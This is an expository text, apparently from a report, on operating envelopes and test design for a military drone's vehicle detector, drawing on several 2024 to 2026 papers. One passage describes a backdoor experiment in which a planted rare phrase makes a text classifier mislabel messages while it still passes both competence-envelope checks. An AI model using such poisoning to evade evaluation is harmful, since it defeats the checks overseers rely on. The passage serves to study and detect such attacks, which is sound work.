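Many developers already publish two kinds of document that overlap with an envelope. A model card usually describes a model's intended uses, its known weaknesses and its test results, sometimes broken down by condition. A data card, or datasheet, describes a dataset, including where and when people collected it, what it contains and who labelled it.

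A data card can suggest conditions that the envelope leaves out. If it records that every training image came from two provinces between May and September, a buyer elsewhere knows to ask about roofs, crops and local types of lorry, although the envelope lists none of these. The card has to count combinations of conditions as well as single ones. For Shaya's radar data, a table of vehicle type against viewing angle would have shown at once which images were missing.

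These documents usually omit any commitment from the developer about performance in use. A model card may report 90 per cent recall on a test set without giving the limits within which the developer commits to that figure, or what a user should do outside them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the conditions of use are "part of the claim itself" and should not be added afterwards as a qualification.

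Another limit of a model card is that it covers only the model, while the drone's errors also depend on the camera, its software and the way the screen presents the reports. An envelope for the detector alone leaves out the same parts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) relays a recommendation to use "system cards", which document the whole system, because one system may contain several interacting models.

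### The objection from the battlefield

The list works for cars partly because roads follow standard designs and other drivers seldom try to defeat the system. Richard and colleagues object to copying it for military command and control, the work of directing forces. They argue that developers of automated vehicles can state road classes, speeds and weather more or less in advance, but a contested operational space "resists comparable specification" and also contains an adversary.

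The August 2026 paper covers AI agents, which plan, use tools and remember earlier sessions. It explicitly excludes conventional learned models such as the drone's detector. Its account of where testing methods fall short is based on a review of 240 published testing practices and about a dozen interviews, with no original trials. Applying the objection to the drone therefore requires a further argument.

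Several of the eight conditions, such as the sun's position and the camera's resolution, are as easy to specify in war as in peace because opponents cannot change them. But opponents can lay smoke, adopt new netting, move at night and park among trees. If they learned the limits in the table, they would know where to put their vehicles. Suppose that dense woods and towns cover 15 per cent of a district and opponents keep 60 per cent of their vehicles there. A drone that avoids those areas and has 85 per cent recall everywhere else will find 0.4 × 85 = 34 per cent of the district's vehicles. Even if every figure in the envelope were correct, a commander who read "at least 80 per cent" as applying to the whole district would expect the drone to find more than twice as many vehicles as it does.

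Richard and colleagues propose that testers declare an operational space for a particular role under stated assumptions, take a structured sample of it, and claim coverage only of what they declared, rather than try to enumerate everything that might happen. For future work, they suggest adapting methods that regulated civilian industries use to generate test scenarios from an ontology, a formal catalogue of the things in a domain and the relations between them. For the drone, testers might use such a catalogue to combine netting, a treeline and a cold engine into a scene that nobody had thought to photograph.

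They argue that when testing cannot remove an uncertainty, someone should be responsible for it, and the evidence should expire under stated conditions. For example, a named officer might have to withdraw the figures for concealment as soon as troops report a new kind of netting. This remedy is sensible, and it applies to the detector at least as well as to agents because a detector's inputs are easier to sample. It makes clear what a coverage figure refers to, but it cannot protect the drone against a tactic that nobody put in the declaration.

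### Narrow enough to test, wide enough to use

Each level that the developers exclude makes the envelope easier to test and the drone less useful. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad or too narrow. The drone's envelope is narrow. Eight conditions with four levels each make 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, of which the envelope permits 864, or 1.3 per cent. That percentage overstates how narrow the envelope is, because some combinations are more common than others and the crew can choose the camera, height and viewing angle.

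Terrain, ground cover, visibility and sun height depend on where and when the mission takes place. Suppose each is within its limits on 90 per cent of planned missions. If they vary independently, all four are within their limits on 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of missions. The share could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on how often the conditions fall outside their limits together. Snow, fog and low sun tend to coincide, so the share would probably be above 66 per cent. But most of the missions ruled out would then be in winter, and an army that expected to fight in winter might reasonably reject a drone even if it could fly on most days of the year.

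The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises developers of automated vehicles to consider restricting the stated operating conditions further if they cannot demonstrate enough safety within them. This suits a vehicle whose operator chooses where it goes. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* mentions low-speed shuttles that follow predefined routes, and such a shuttle can be useful within a very small ODD because its passengers come to it. The advice is harder to apply to a reconnaissance drone, which has to go wherever the vehicles it is looking for are.

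Narrowing an envelope also tends to raise the performance figures measured within it, which makes products hard to compare. Lin and colleagues describe this problem with the reports that California required from companies testing automated cars, which recorded how often the automated system disengaged. The rates depended on the routes and conditions each company chose as well as the quality of its system. Similarly, a detector with 90 per cent recall in open desert may be worse than one with 82 per cent recall across desert, farmland and villages. To compare them, a buyer needs results for the conditions they share.

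Part of the trade-off disappears if the envelope has more than two outcomes. ISO already allows a vehicle to continue in a less capable mode, and the drone could do something similar. Suppose recall is 62 per cent when snow covers more than half the ground. The developers could permit flights in those conditions if the detector is used only to suggest places for a person to look and nobody relies on a search that finds nothing. The crew would keep some of the benefit, and the detector would still meet the 80 per cent requirement wherever the developers had promised it.

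Developers can also start with a narrow envelope and add levels as evidence comes in. BSI and ISO both describe writing an ODD as this kind of iterative process. Each addition creates more work than its one line in the table suggests. Permitting full snow at the ordinary standard, again with the sun at least 25° above the horizon, would add 216 condition cells, a quarter more than before. A buyer can decide whether that is worth paying for by counting the missions that snow would otherwise cancel.

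## Deriving the envelope from the training data

The boundary can be drawn around the conditions covered by the images the developers already have, rather than taken from a written list of conditions that a buyer wants or an expert expects. Each image needs a record of its circumstances, such as the height of the sun and the share of the ground under snow. The record makes the image a point in a space with one dimension per condition, and the boundary is drawn where these points lie. It also needs performance figures before it is an operating envelope.

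### Ranges and convex hulls

Suppose the drone's training set consists of two blocks of images. The summer images show no snow and a sun between 20° and 60° above the horizon. The winter images show snow on 80 to 100 per cent of the ground and a sun between 10° and 20°.

The simplest boundary runs from the lowest to the highest value of each variable. Here it is a box that admits any amount of snow and any sun between 10° and 60°. A convex hull is tighter. It is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every image, like a rubber band stretched around pins, and it consists of all the weighted averages of the images:

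hull = { Σ wᵢxᵢ : every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1 }

| Snow on the ground | Sun height | Images nearby | In the box | In the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15° | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 60° | No | Yes | No |
| 50% | 40° | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the midpoint between a summer image with the sun at 60° and a winter image with full snow and the sun at 20°. No image shows snow under a high sun, yet both boundaries include some of these conditions. Accuracy can be lower in such gaps. In Shaya's radar experiment, a range or hull built from training images at 15° and 60° would include 30° and 45°, where accuracy was about fifteen points lower.

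### A kernel around every record

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single outline with a small region around each record. The method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, takes a table with one row per record and one column per variable, with the columns scaled so that degrees and percentages are comparable.

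The program first sets some records aside and merges records whose differences are too small for the recording instruments to detect. A drone hovering over one field produces hundreds of nearly identical frames, which would otherwise distort the program's estimate of the usual gap between records. In one test, duplicates reduced the overlap with the region derived from clean data to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and merging them raised it to 0.94.

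The program then places a kernel, a smooth bump, on each remaining record. The kernel of record i gives a condition x the score

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² ÷ σᵢₖ²)

which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The sum runs over the variables k, and σᵢₖ is the width of the bump along variable k. Apart from a small term that keeps the width above zero, the program sets it by

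σᵢₖ² = (ln N) · g² · exp(−dᵢₖ ÷ g)

Here N is the number of records, g is the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ is the distance along variable k from record i to its nearest neighbour. With 1,000 records, the widest bumps are about 2.6 median gaps wide, enough to bridge the spaces between neighbours. If the nearest neighbour is five median gaps away along some variable, the bump is about a twelfth as wide in that direction, so a single stray image extends the region very little.

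The scores combine as

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

so two records that each give a score of 0.5 give 0.75 together. If the developers also have records of conditions that must stay outside, the program shrinks the bumps that contribute most there until all those records score below a set limit.

The records set aside at the start determine the threshold score above which a condition counts as inside the region. With 999 records and a permitted exclusion rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the hundredth-lowest score. A new record of the same kind then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling outside. This step does not limit how often the region includes unfamiliar conditions. Christensen and colleagues prove separately that the region approaches the true region as records accumulate, provided the records are spread evenly over the true region.

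They tested the method on shapes whose true outline they knew, using 1,000 random points inside each. The table gives the overlap between the estimated and true shapes, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

| True shape | Convex hull | Kernel region |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Two separate discs | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Curved band | 0.34 | 0.78 |

The hull did well on the ring because the hole was only a sixteenth of the disc. Several standard statistical methods distinguished points inside the envelope from points outside it about as well as the kernels, or slightly better. The kernel method adds reproducibility, because the same records give the same region in whatever order they arrive, and a certifying authority can check that.

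More variables make the task harder. On a shape with five variables, the region at a threshold of 0.5 admitted 86 per cent of the test points outside the shape. With a threshold chosen from held-out records, the region excluded at least 93 per cent of outside points in a set of tests that included the same shape. The drone's list has eight conditions, so its developers should not pick a threshold by hand.

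Christensen and colleagues also compared their region with an existing written envelope, for experimental neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. One network advises the pilot to climb or descend. Its written envelope is a box with four limits: another aircraft within 3,000 feet above or below, a climb or descent of at most 3,000 feet a minute, up to 40 seconds before the closest approach, and any of nine previous instructions. From 622,110 recorded states, the program built a region that lay almost entirely inside the box. But at the loosest threshold, the region contained only 63 per cent of the test samples that fell inside the box. For a second network, which advises turns, the figure was 66 per cent. At the threshold for a 10 per cent exclusion rate, the figures fell to 59 and 46 per cent.

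Even 63 per cent probably overstates how much of the box the records fill. The researchers placed half of their million test samples close to recorded states and scattered the other half across the box and slightly beyond. About 79 per cent of all samples lay inside the box, and 63 per cent of those is about half of the full million. The region may therefore contain the samples placed near records and hardly any others.

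In a further test, they removed every record in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of their closest approach. The hull still contained 55 per cent of points in this gap. The kernel region contained 4 per cent, which fell to 0.6 per cent when the program was given the removed records as examples of what to exclude.

The program treats every variable as a position on a line, which works poorly for some of them. Bearings of 179° and −179° are two degrees apart, but the program treats them as 358 degrees apart. Camera models have no natural distance between them, so the drone's developers would do better to build a separate region for each model.

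### Adding how often each condition occurs

The kernel program keeps a count of the records it merges, but the counts do not affect the shape of the region. A yes-or-no boundary treats a condition that fills half the year in the same way as one that occurs on a few days. Suppose deep snow makes up 2 per cent of the drone's use, and its recogniser is right 60 per cent of the time there and 95 per cent elsewhere. With the frequency known, the developers can permit deep snow and calculate what it costs:

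accuracy = Σ P(c) · accuracy(c) = 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 60 = 94.3 per cent

where P(c) is the probability of condition cell c.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes how to build an envelope with such probabilities, which it calls a "probabilistically extended ontology". The modeller starts with a catalogue of the things and properties that can occur, which divides all situations into classes much like condition cells. The modeller then specifies how often each level of each property occurs and how one property depends on another. For the drone, these inputs might be patchy snow in 13 per cent of cases, a sun below 25° in 22 per cent, and a rule that snow becomes likelier as the sun gets lower. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination, so the modeller doesn't have to fill in a huge table of conditional probabilities. The paper applies this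 method to driverless trains, a complex domain.

The frequencies come from outside statistics such as weather records, so strictly speaking this method does not derive the envelope from the training data. Developers can compare the training data with these frequencies and use them to reweight old test results for the expected use.

Weighting by frequency can also hide a failure. The paper describes a hypothetical detector of people on railway tracks that misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average is about 1 in 100 million, which would satisfy a requirement set at that level. The paper proposes applying the requirement within each group. The drone's written envelope already does this by requiring 80 per cent recall at every permitted level. Without that rule, a detector that found 90 per cent of vehicles elsewhere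 and none in deep snow could pass with an average recall of 88 per cent.

### The competence envelope

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measure how a model behaves as its circumstances get worse. They use four axes of stress: how far the inputs have drifted from the training data, how scarce the training examples were, how much of the data is corrupted, and how far limited hardware has degraded the system. Their "competence envelope" is the set of circumstances in which two conditions hold:

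inclusion rate ≥ 0.88 and explanation drift ≤ 0.20

The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the researchers calibrate these sets so that 90 per cent should contain the right answer. The inclusion rate, which statisticians call conformal coverage, is the share that actually contain it. Explanation drift is 1 − cos(φ, φ₀), where φ lists how much the model relies on each feature of the input and φ₀ is the same list for a reference model. It is zero when both models rely on the same features in the same proportions.

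In the main test, the researchers trained a simple model to predict, from wording alone, whether a message would be among the most or the least forwarded. The training messages were posted in January 2026 by eleven Telegram channels that report on war. The researchers tested the model on each month from January to May, with training sets of five sizes between 300 and 4,000 messages. Only four of the 25 combinations met both conditions, and these were January and February with 2,400 or 4,000 training messages. The smaller training sets failed on explanation drift in every month, and the larger ones failed on the inclusion rate from March onward.

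The errors from scarce data and corrupted labels were roughly additive, although Shakhovska and colleagues had expected stresses to compound. Their envelope still shrinks quickly under several stresses, because failing either condition is enough to leave it. Compressing the model by removing the 70 per cent of its weights closest to zero raised explanation drift to 0.26, while the inclusion rate stayed at 0.88. If this result carries over to images, it would matter for a detector compressed to fit a drone's small processor.

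This approach may not carry over to the drone's detector, which is a deep network. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that explanation drift is easiest to interpret for simple models. When they repeated the test with a small language model, also a deep network, the drift stayed at or above 0.20 whatever the size of the training set, so by their own limits that model had no competence envelope. They also report that explanation drift barely changes over time, and take this as evidence that the two conditions detect different failures. In the main test, however, they calculated the drift from the trained model rather than from each month's messages, so it could not have changed from month to month.

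### Unrecorded conditions, convenient data and wrong answers

None of these methods covers a variable that nobody recorded. If two images have the same values for all eight conditions, they occupy the same point, even if one shows a field of solar panels. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes adding variables to divide the classes further until the failure rate is the same throughout each one. If the detector misses more vehicles near solar panels, the panels become a property in the catalogue. The paper concedes that developers can hardly do this systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. The rule is sound, but developers can apply it only after they have noticed the failures.

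A region fitted to the data can also reflect the conditions in which people collected images rather than those in which the drone has to work. Developers fly when conditions are easy, so the region may exclude fog simply because nobody flew in it. It may also include a practice range where no one will ever fight. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the region and that valid conditions missing from the records stay outside. They offer the region as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, to support experts rather than replace them. Outside statistics help with the weather, but there are no published statistics on how often camouflage netting is used.

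A model can also be wrong on inputs close to its training data, as the Telegram experiment shows for the model trained on 2,400 messages. The researchers measured input drift by how easily a second model could tell a month's messages from January's, where 0 means it could not tell them apart.

| Month | Input drift | Inclusion rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.20 | 93.3% | 83.5% |
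| February | 0.40 | 89.0% | 75.2% |
| March | 0.75 | 87.2% | 71.7% |
| April | 0.65 | 83.9% | 68.2% |
| May | 0.57 | 81.5% | 65.2% |

The model did worse in May than in March, even though May's messages were more like January's. One possible explanation is a concept shift, in which similar wording no longer attracted the same readers. A measure based only on the messages would not detect such a shift. Even in January, well inside the envelope, about one answer in six was wrong. Shakhovska and colleagues report the inclusion rates for the later months as measurements rather than guarantees, because the calibration assumes that new messages resemble the old ones.

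The researchers also show how an attacker could exploit a cue that is absent from ordinary data. They planted a rare phrase in many of the popular training messages, then added it to unpopular ones. The model misclassified 88 per cent of these as popular, compared with 28 per cent without the planting. Its accuracy on validation messages rose from 73 to 89 per cent, and its inclusion rate stayed at 90 per cent. Explanation drift rose with the strength of the attack, which the researchers present as the warning sign. But it reached only 0.18, so the compromised model would have met both conditions of the competence envelope. A drift limit low enough to reject it would also have rejected the clean model trained on 2,400 messages, which had the same drift.

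### Comparing the list with the data

The written list and the data-derived region contain different kinds of errors, so the places where they disagree are worth examining. Christensen and colleagues suggest using such a comparison to direct experts' attention. For the drone, the developers could count the training images in each condition cell and compare the counts with the list and with how often they expect the drone to operate in that cell. The table shows this comparison for ground cover and sun height in a hypothetical set of 10,000 images.

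| Ground cover and sun height | Written list | Training images | Expected share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare or green, sun above 10° | Permitted | 9,900 | 87% |
| Patchy snow, sun above 45° | Permitted | 0 | 1% |
| Patchy snow, sun at 25–45° | Permitted | 60 | 5% |
| Patchy snow, sun at 10–25° | Excluded | 40 | 7% |

In the second row, the list permits a combination that the training data does not cover. The developers should first ask whether the combination can occur where the drone will fly. The gap would be harmless in the far north of Norway, where the sun never reaches 45°, but not in the Alps in late spring. If the combination can occur, the developers should test the detector on labelled images of it. The detector may fail without having trained on such images, but it may also cope with bright snow because it has learned from bright sand. If it passes, the entry can stay. If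 it fails, or nobody can obtain the images, the developers should exclude the combination or permit the detector only as an aid to a person who searches the video. Exclusion may well be the easiest option, since the combination accounts for only 1 per cent of use.

The third row is easier to miss because its cell contains 60 images, which might be enough for a kernel region to include it. But those images make up 0.6 per cent of the training set, while the cell's conditions account for 5 per cent of use, so adding images there would probably help most. After retraining on the new images, the developers would have to measure performance again in every cell.

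The condition in the last row, patchy snow under a low sun, appears in the training data but not on the experts' list. Forty images do not justify permitting it, since the experts may have excluded it because long shadows on white ground look like vehicles. Still, it accounts for 7 per cent of expected use, more than the other two snow rows together. If the army needs to fly on winter afternoons, it has a good reason to pay for a test in these conditions.

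## Testing whether the system performs across the envelope

The cost of such a test depends mainly on how many vehicles the testers have to film. The drone's written envelope has eight conditions at four levels each, which makes 65,536 combinations, or cells. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of the vehicles in one cell, it must find the vehicle in each of about 300 independent trials. Testing every cell in this way would take about 19.7 million trials.

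### Where the 300 comes from

Suppose the detector misses exactly 1 per cent of the vehicles in a cell. It then finds any one vehicle with probability 0.99 and, if the trials are independent, n vehicles in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. The testers want a detector this poor to pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials. For any small miss rate p, the number needed is roughly 3 ÷ p, so a limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials.

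The drone's developers permit only 864 of the cells, which would reduce the total to 259,200 trials. They also promise a recall of only 80 per cent. Detecting all fourteen of fourteen vehicles would be enough to support that claim, since 0.8¹⁴ is less than 0.05. But a detector with a true recall of 90 per cent would pass that test only 23 per cent of the time. A larger sample lets the testers accept some misses. With 400 vehicles per cell, a measured recall of about 84 per cent is enough, and a detector with 90 per cent recall would almost always pass. Testing all 864 cells this way would take 345,600 trials.

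Two trials are independent only if the result of one gives no information about the result of the other, so successive frames of a video can't be counted as independent trials. Ten seconds of film at 30 frames a second contain 300 pictures of the same parked lorry, but each frame is nearly the same as the last, and a frozen detector always gives the same answer to the same image. If the detector misses the lorry in the first frame because a net breaks up its outline, it will probably miss it in the other 299. Pai makes the same point about the camera on a taxiing aircraft, whose frames all come from one continuous approach to a sign.

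A standard correction gives the number of independent trials that the frames are worth:

effective trials = frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same vehicle. With ten lorries, 30 frames of each and a correlation of 0.8, 300 frames are worth about 12 trials. Even different lorries are not fully independent if the testers film them on one flight, because they share the same light, the same field and the same dust on the lens. Testers should therefore spread the vehicles over many flights and count vehicles rather than frames.

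### Covering pairs of levels

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cells that need testing. Each tested cell contains one level of each of the eight conditions, so it covers 28 pairs of levels. If testers choose cells that overlap as little as possible, they can cover every permitted pair with 20 cells and every permitted triple with 90.

| What the tests cover | Cells | Trials at 300 per cell | Trials at 400 per cell |
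|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 65,536 | 19.7 million | 26.2 million |
| Every permitted cell | 864 | 259,200 | 345,600 |
| Every permitted triple of levels | 90 | 27,000 | 36,000 |
| Every permitted pair of levels | 20 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

The evidence in the drone's envelope came from testing each condition separately, with 3,200 vehicles in total. Testing every pair of conditions would take 8,000, a modest increase that is worthwhile for finding failures under combined conditions, such as snow with low sun.

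Testing only the 20 cells assumes that each failure can be caused by just two levels occurring together. If the detector fails only when patchy snow, haze and a shallow camera angle coincide, the 20 cells may not include that combination.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much such a reduced set of tests can miss. They studied models that answer questions about photographs, and altered both the photograph and the wording of the question. They applied five kinds of change to each, such as blur in the photograph or typing errors in the question, at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. They ran all of them, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have found.

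For the two most accurate of their four models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly in the original form and under each change applied alone. Between 26 and 29 per cent of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes. Yet fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed, so an average over all tests would have looked excellent. The next table shows how many of the affected questions each method found with 25 combined tests per question.

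| How the testers choose the 25 tests | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| To cover every pair of factor levels | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% |

The pairwise tests missed more than 40% of the affected questions. They treated the type and strength of each of the two changes as four separate factors, and the failures tended to depend on particular combinations of all four.

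Starting with the strongest changes, much like firing a missile at its temperature limits, worked better. But of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 11 to 14 per cent failed at a milder one. The program generated the changes afresh at each strength, so a mild typing error could fall in a different word from a strong one, and these failures do not necessarily mean that milder changes are harder.

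Chance explains little of the result. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90 per cent failed again, while fewer than 1 per cent of comparable passed tests failed on repetition. The percentages themselves may not apply to vehicle detection, since the models were small by current standards, the task was different and all the changes were artificial.

### Sampling by use, by risk or by search

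Testers who need only an overall failure rate can sample test flights in proportion to expected use. About 300 trials in total would then support an overall miss rate below 1 per cent, however many cells there are. This assumes the testers know how often each condition will occur and that those frequencies will stay the same.

When trials are chosen at random to match expected use, a good average can hide a failure in rare conditions. A cell that makes up 0.5 per cent of use has a 22 per cent chance of never appearing in 300 trials. Random choice was also the least effective method in the table above, where every combination counted equally. The first requirement for test cases in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* is that they cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Testers can cover rare conditions and still estimate average performance by setting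 a minimum number of trials for each important cell and then reweighting the results to match expected use.

Sampling by risk puts more of the tests where failures are likely or serious. For the learned order in the table, for example, Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they had caused failures in other models, then used the ranking to test a new model on new photographs. With ten tests per question, this order found about 70 per cent of the affected questions, compared with about 30 per cent when testing started with the strongest changes.

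The method assumes that a new model will fail where earlier ones did. For the drone, testers could use the failures of version 3.1 to plan the tests of version 3.2 with almost no extra work. Building such a history from nothing would have taken at least 327,000 runs of the other models in the experiment, so Wan and Wang recommend the method mainly for reusing tests that developers have already done. The ranking can also be wrong after retraining. When Levy Birkental and colleagues added foggy images to their training set, their detector became worse under clear skies, where testers using a ranking based on the old version would probably have run few tests.

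An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. Suppose the drone's detector has enough recall at a visibility of 10 kilometres and too little at 2. A tester who tries 6 kilometres next, and keeps halving the remaining range, can locate the limit to within half a kilometre in four tests, whereas testing every half-kilometre would take fifteen. This works only if recall crosses the required level once, and the partial recovery of one model's performance in the heaviest simulated snow shows that it can cross more than once.

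Wan and Wang's results support testing near conditions already known to cause failures, although they fixed the order of their tests in advance rather than searching adaptively. For Qwen2.5-VL, the full-strength tests missed about two-fifths of the affected questions. Tests with the image change at full strength and the text change one step lower would have exposed more than half of the missed questions.

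Testers should keep the results of any search for failures separate from the sample they use to estimate a failure rate. They chose the tests in that search because they expected failures, so counting them in the estimate would make the detector look worse than it is in ordinary use. Discarding the failures altogether would be a worse mistake, because they show which limits in the envelope are wrong.

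### Predicting the cells nobody tested

Statistical models can estimate performance in untested cells from the results in tested ones. The simplest models assume that conditions act independently. If a system stays correct on 90 per cent of images after one change, 80 per cent after a second and 70 per cent after a third, it should be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, when all three occur together. Testing two changes at a time shows whether the assumption is reasonable.

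*TestifAI* describes a method that also allows for interactions. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose answers are averaged, on tests with at most two changes, then uses the forest to predict the results of tests with three or four. With three kinds of change at five strengths each, the method requires running 91 tests and predicts the results of the other 125. The researchers tried it on five tasks, including detecting objects in road scenes, and checked the predictions by running the predicted tests.

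The method reduced the number of model runs needed by 60 to 80 per cent. The reported error was below 7 per cent when averaged over groups of combinations, but it reached 10.9 percentage points in the group where all three changes were strong, which contained no tested combinations. With an error of that size, a system with a predicted recall of 88 per cent could have an actual recall of 77 per cent, below the drone's requirement.

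Such predictions assume that the pattern found in pairs of conditions continues when more of them coincide, so they are least reliable in the cells where testers would most like to avoid test flights. For the drone, testers could use the predictions to choose which of the 864 cells to test next, and require real images before permitting use in any cell whose predicted recall is close to 80 per cent.

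The savings may also be smaller outdoors. Snow, low sun and poor visibility tend to occur together, so testers may be unable to test one or two of them at a time, as the method requires.

### Simulated and synthetic images

Simulation can supply conditions that are rare, dangerous or out of season. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) discuss a system that, much like the drone, finds people and vehicles in aerial video and plots their positions on a map. They propose combining evidence that varies in realism, from video games and blurred footage to video from drones with better and worse cameras.

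Cheap early tests of this kind can reveal conditions that the envelope leaves out. When Seif and colleagues plotted their detector's mistakes, most of the missed and incorrect detections were near the edges of the picture. Position in the picture is not one of the eight conditions in the drone's envelope. The drone's developers could add it, or have the crew keep the area they are searching near the centre of the picture. The paper does not measure how many real tests the combined evidence could replace, and it leaves the method of combining the evidence to future work.

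Tests in simulated snow show how a detector will perform in real snow only if it responds to both in the same way. In its guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense suggests comparing real and synthetic data with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. If those directions differ greatly between the two sets, the simulator probably has a flaw. A close match is weaker evidence that the simulator is adequate, because the detector may rely on a faint detail that contributes little to the overall variation.

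Testers can check realism more directly by comparing the detector's recall on real and simulated images from the same cell. With 400 real and 400 simulated vehicles and a recall of about 85 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points. Confirming that a simulator is realistic in one cell therefore takes about as many real vehicles as testing the detector there. Simulation reduces the number of real tests only if testers assume that a simulator accurate in the cells they checked is also accurate in others.

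The Department of Defense warns against relying on this assumption too heavily. It knows of no method for validating a simulation in regions without live data if the system may behave very differently there. It also advises running the system's actual software in the simulation, with realistic timing and sensor inputs, because a simplified copy could hide important failures. The department's guidebook quotes a Defense Science Board study that recommends simulating thousands of cases and then checking the extreme ones with real tests.

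Wan and Wang checked their synthetic tests on a small scale. Two people examined 300 of the altered questions and judged that all kept their meaning. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 trials, this is good evidence that the changes spoil no more than about 1 per cent of questions. The researchers also reviewed 71 of the recorded failures, chosen from the more doubtful ones, and confirmed 57 as genuine. The other 14 included correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected. These checks show that the tests had the right answers, but not that real users make the same typing errors. Testers using synthetic aerial images would need to check both the labels and the realism of the scene.

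### From a safety target to an error rate

The limits of 1 per cent and 80 per cent are only examples. A real limit should follow from how often the whole system can be allowed to fail.

Pai derives a maximum miss rate for an aircraft camera system that looks for no-entry signs during taxiing. Its software warns the crew if the aircraft approaches a prohibited area. The pilots are also watching for signs, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor, and the target for such failures is at most one per 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of how the system's parts can fail allots the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Since an aircraft passes an average of two signs per flight, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

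The detector examines twelve images as the aircraft approaches, and the software reports a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the detector fails in seven or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss and the results are independent, the requirement is

Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ < 2 × 10⁻⁴

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The left side reaches the target when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1 for a margin, so the detector needs a recall of at least 90 per cent on individual images. At exactly 90 per cent, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000, well below the limit.

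A fairly ordinary detector can thus meet a demanding target, but only if misses in the twelve images are independent, as the calculation assumes. If the detector instead misses each sign in either all twelve images or none, a miss rate of 10 per cent per image means missing 10 per cent of signs, 500 times the target. Even if it misses only one sign in a hundred in all twelve images, perhaps because of unusual dirt or glare, the failure rate is still 50 times the target.

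Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for checking them. The 90 per cent figure is therefore useful as a design goal, but meeting it does not show that the system is safe. Testers also have to measure how often the system misses a sign entirely. By the 3 ÷ p rule, showing that this happens less than once in 5,000 approaches would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

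Pai also calculates how many images are needed to measure the detector's error rate. The formula is

η ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

where ε is the permitted error in the estimate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ to 0.001. The result is 26,393 independent images. This is a cautious figure because the formula makes almost no assumptions about the data. An ordinary normal approximation would reduce it to about 6,800.

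The calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that the camera works and no similar signs are present. It still shows that the drone's envelope is ambiguous, because "80 per cent recall" could apply to single images or to vehicles. With the same six-out-of-twelve rule, 80 per cent recall on single images would mean missing 0.4 per cent of vehicles if the results were independent, but 20 per cent if the system got either all or none of each vehicle's images right. Developers should state the requirement per vehicle, because that is what a commander needs to know.

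### The independent test set

All of these calculations assume that developers did not train the detector on the test images or adjust it to do well on them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to keep that assumption true in operational testing, which evaluates a system under realistic conditions of use.

Besides the usual training and test sets, the manual describes a validation set, which developers use to adjust training, and an independent test set. Developers share the ordinary test set with the testers so both measure the finished model the same way. The independent test set has no images in common with the other three, and the testers do not give it to the developers.

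Withholding the images matters most when developers submit several versions. Suppose each version's true recall is exactly at the required limit, so that it has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If developers submit ten such versions to independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If they can also study the test images between attempts, they can raise the score without improving the detector's performance on other images. Testers should therefore limit the number of attempts or collect new images for the later ones.

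The independent set should represent operational use and draw on existing material such as defence planning scenarios. It can contain real data, synthetic data or both. The Department of Defense requires it to take account of the training data and include new, out-of-distribution examples to show how the system performs when conditions change. The set must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and testers should expand it over time according to a written plan.

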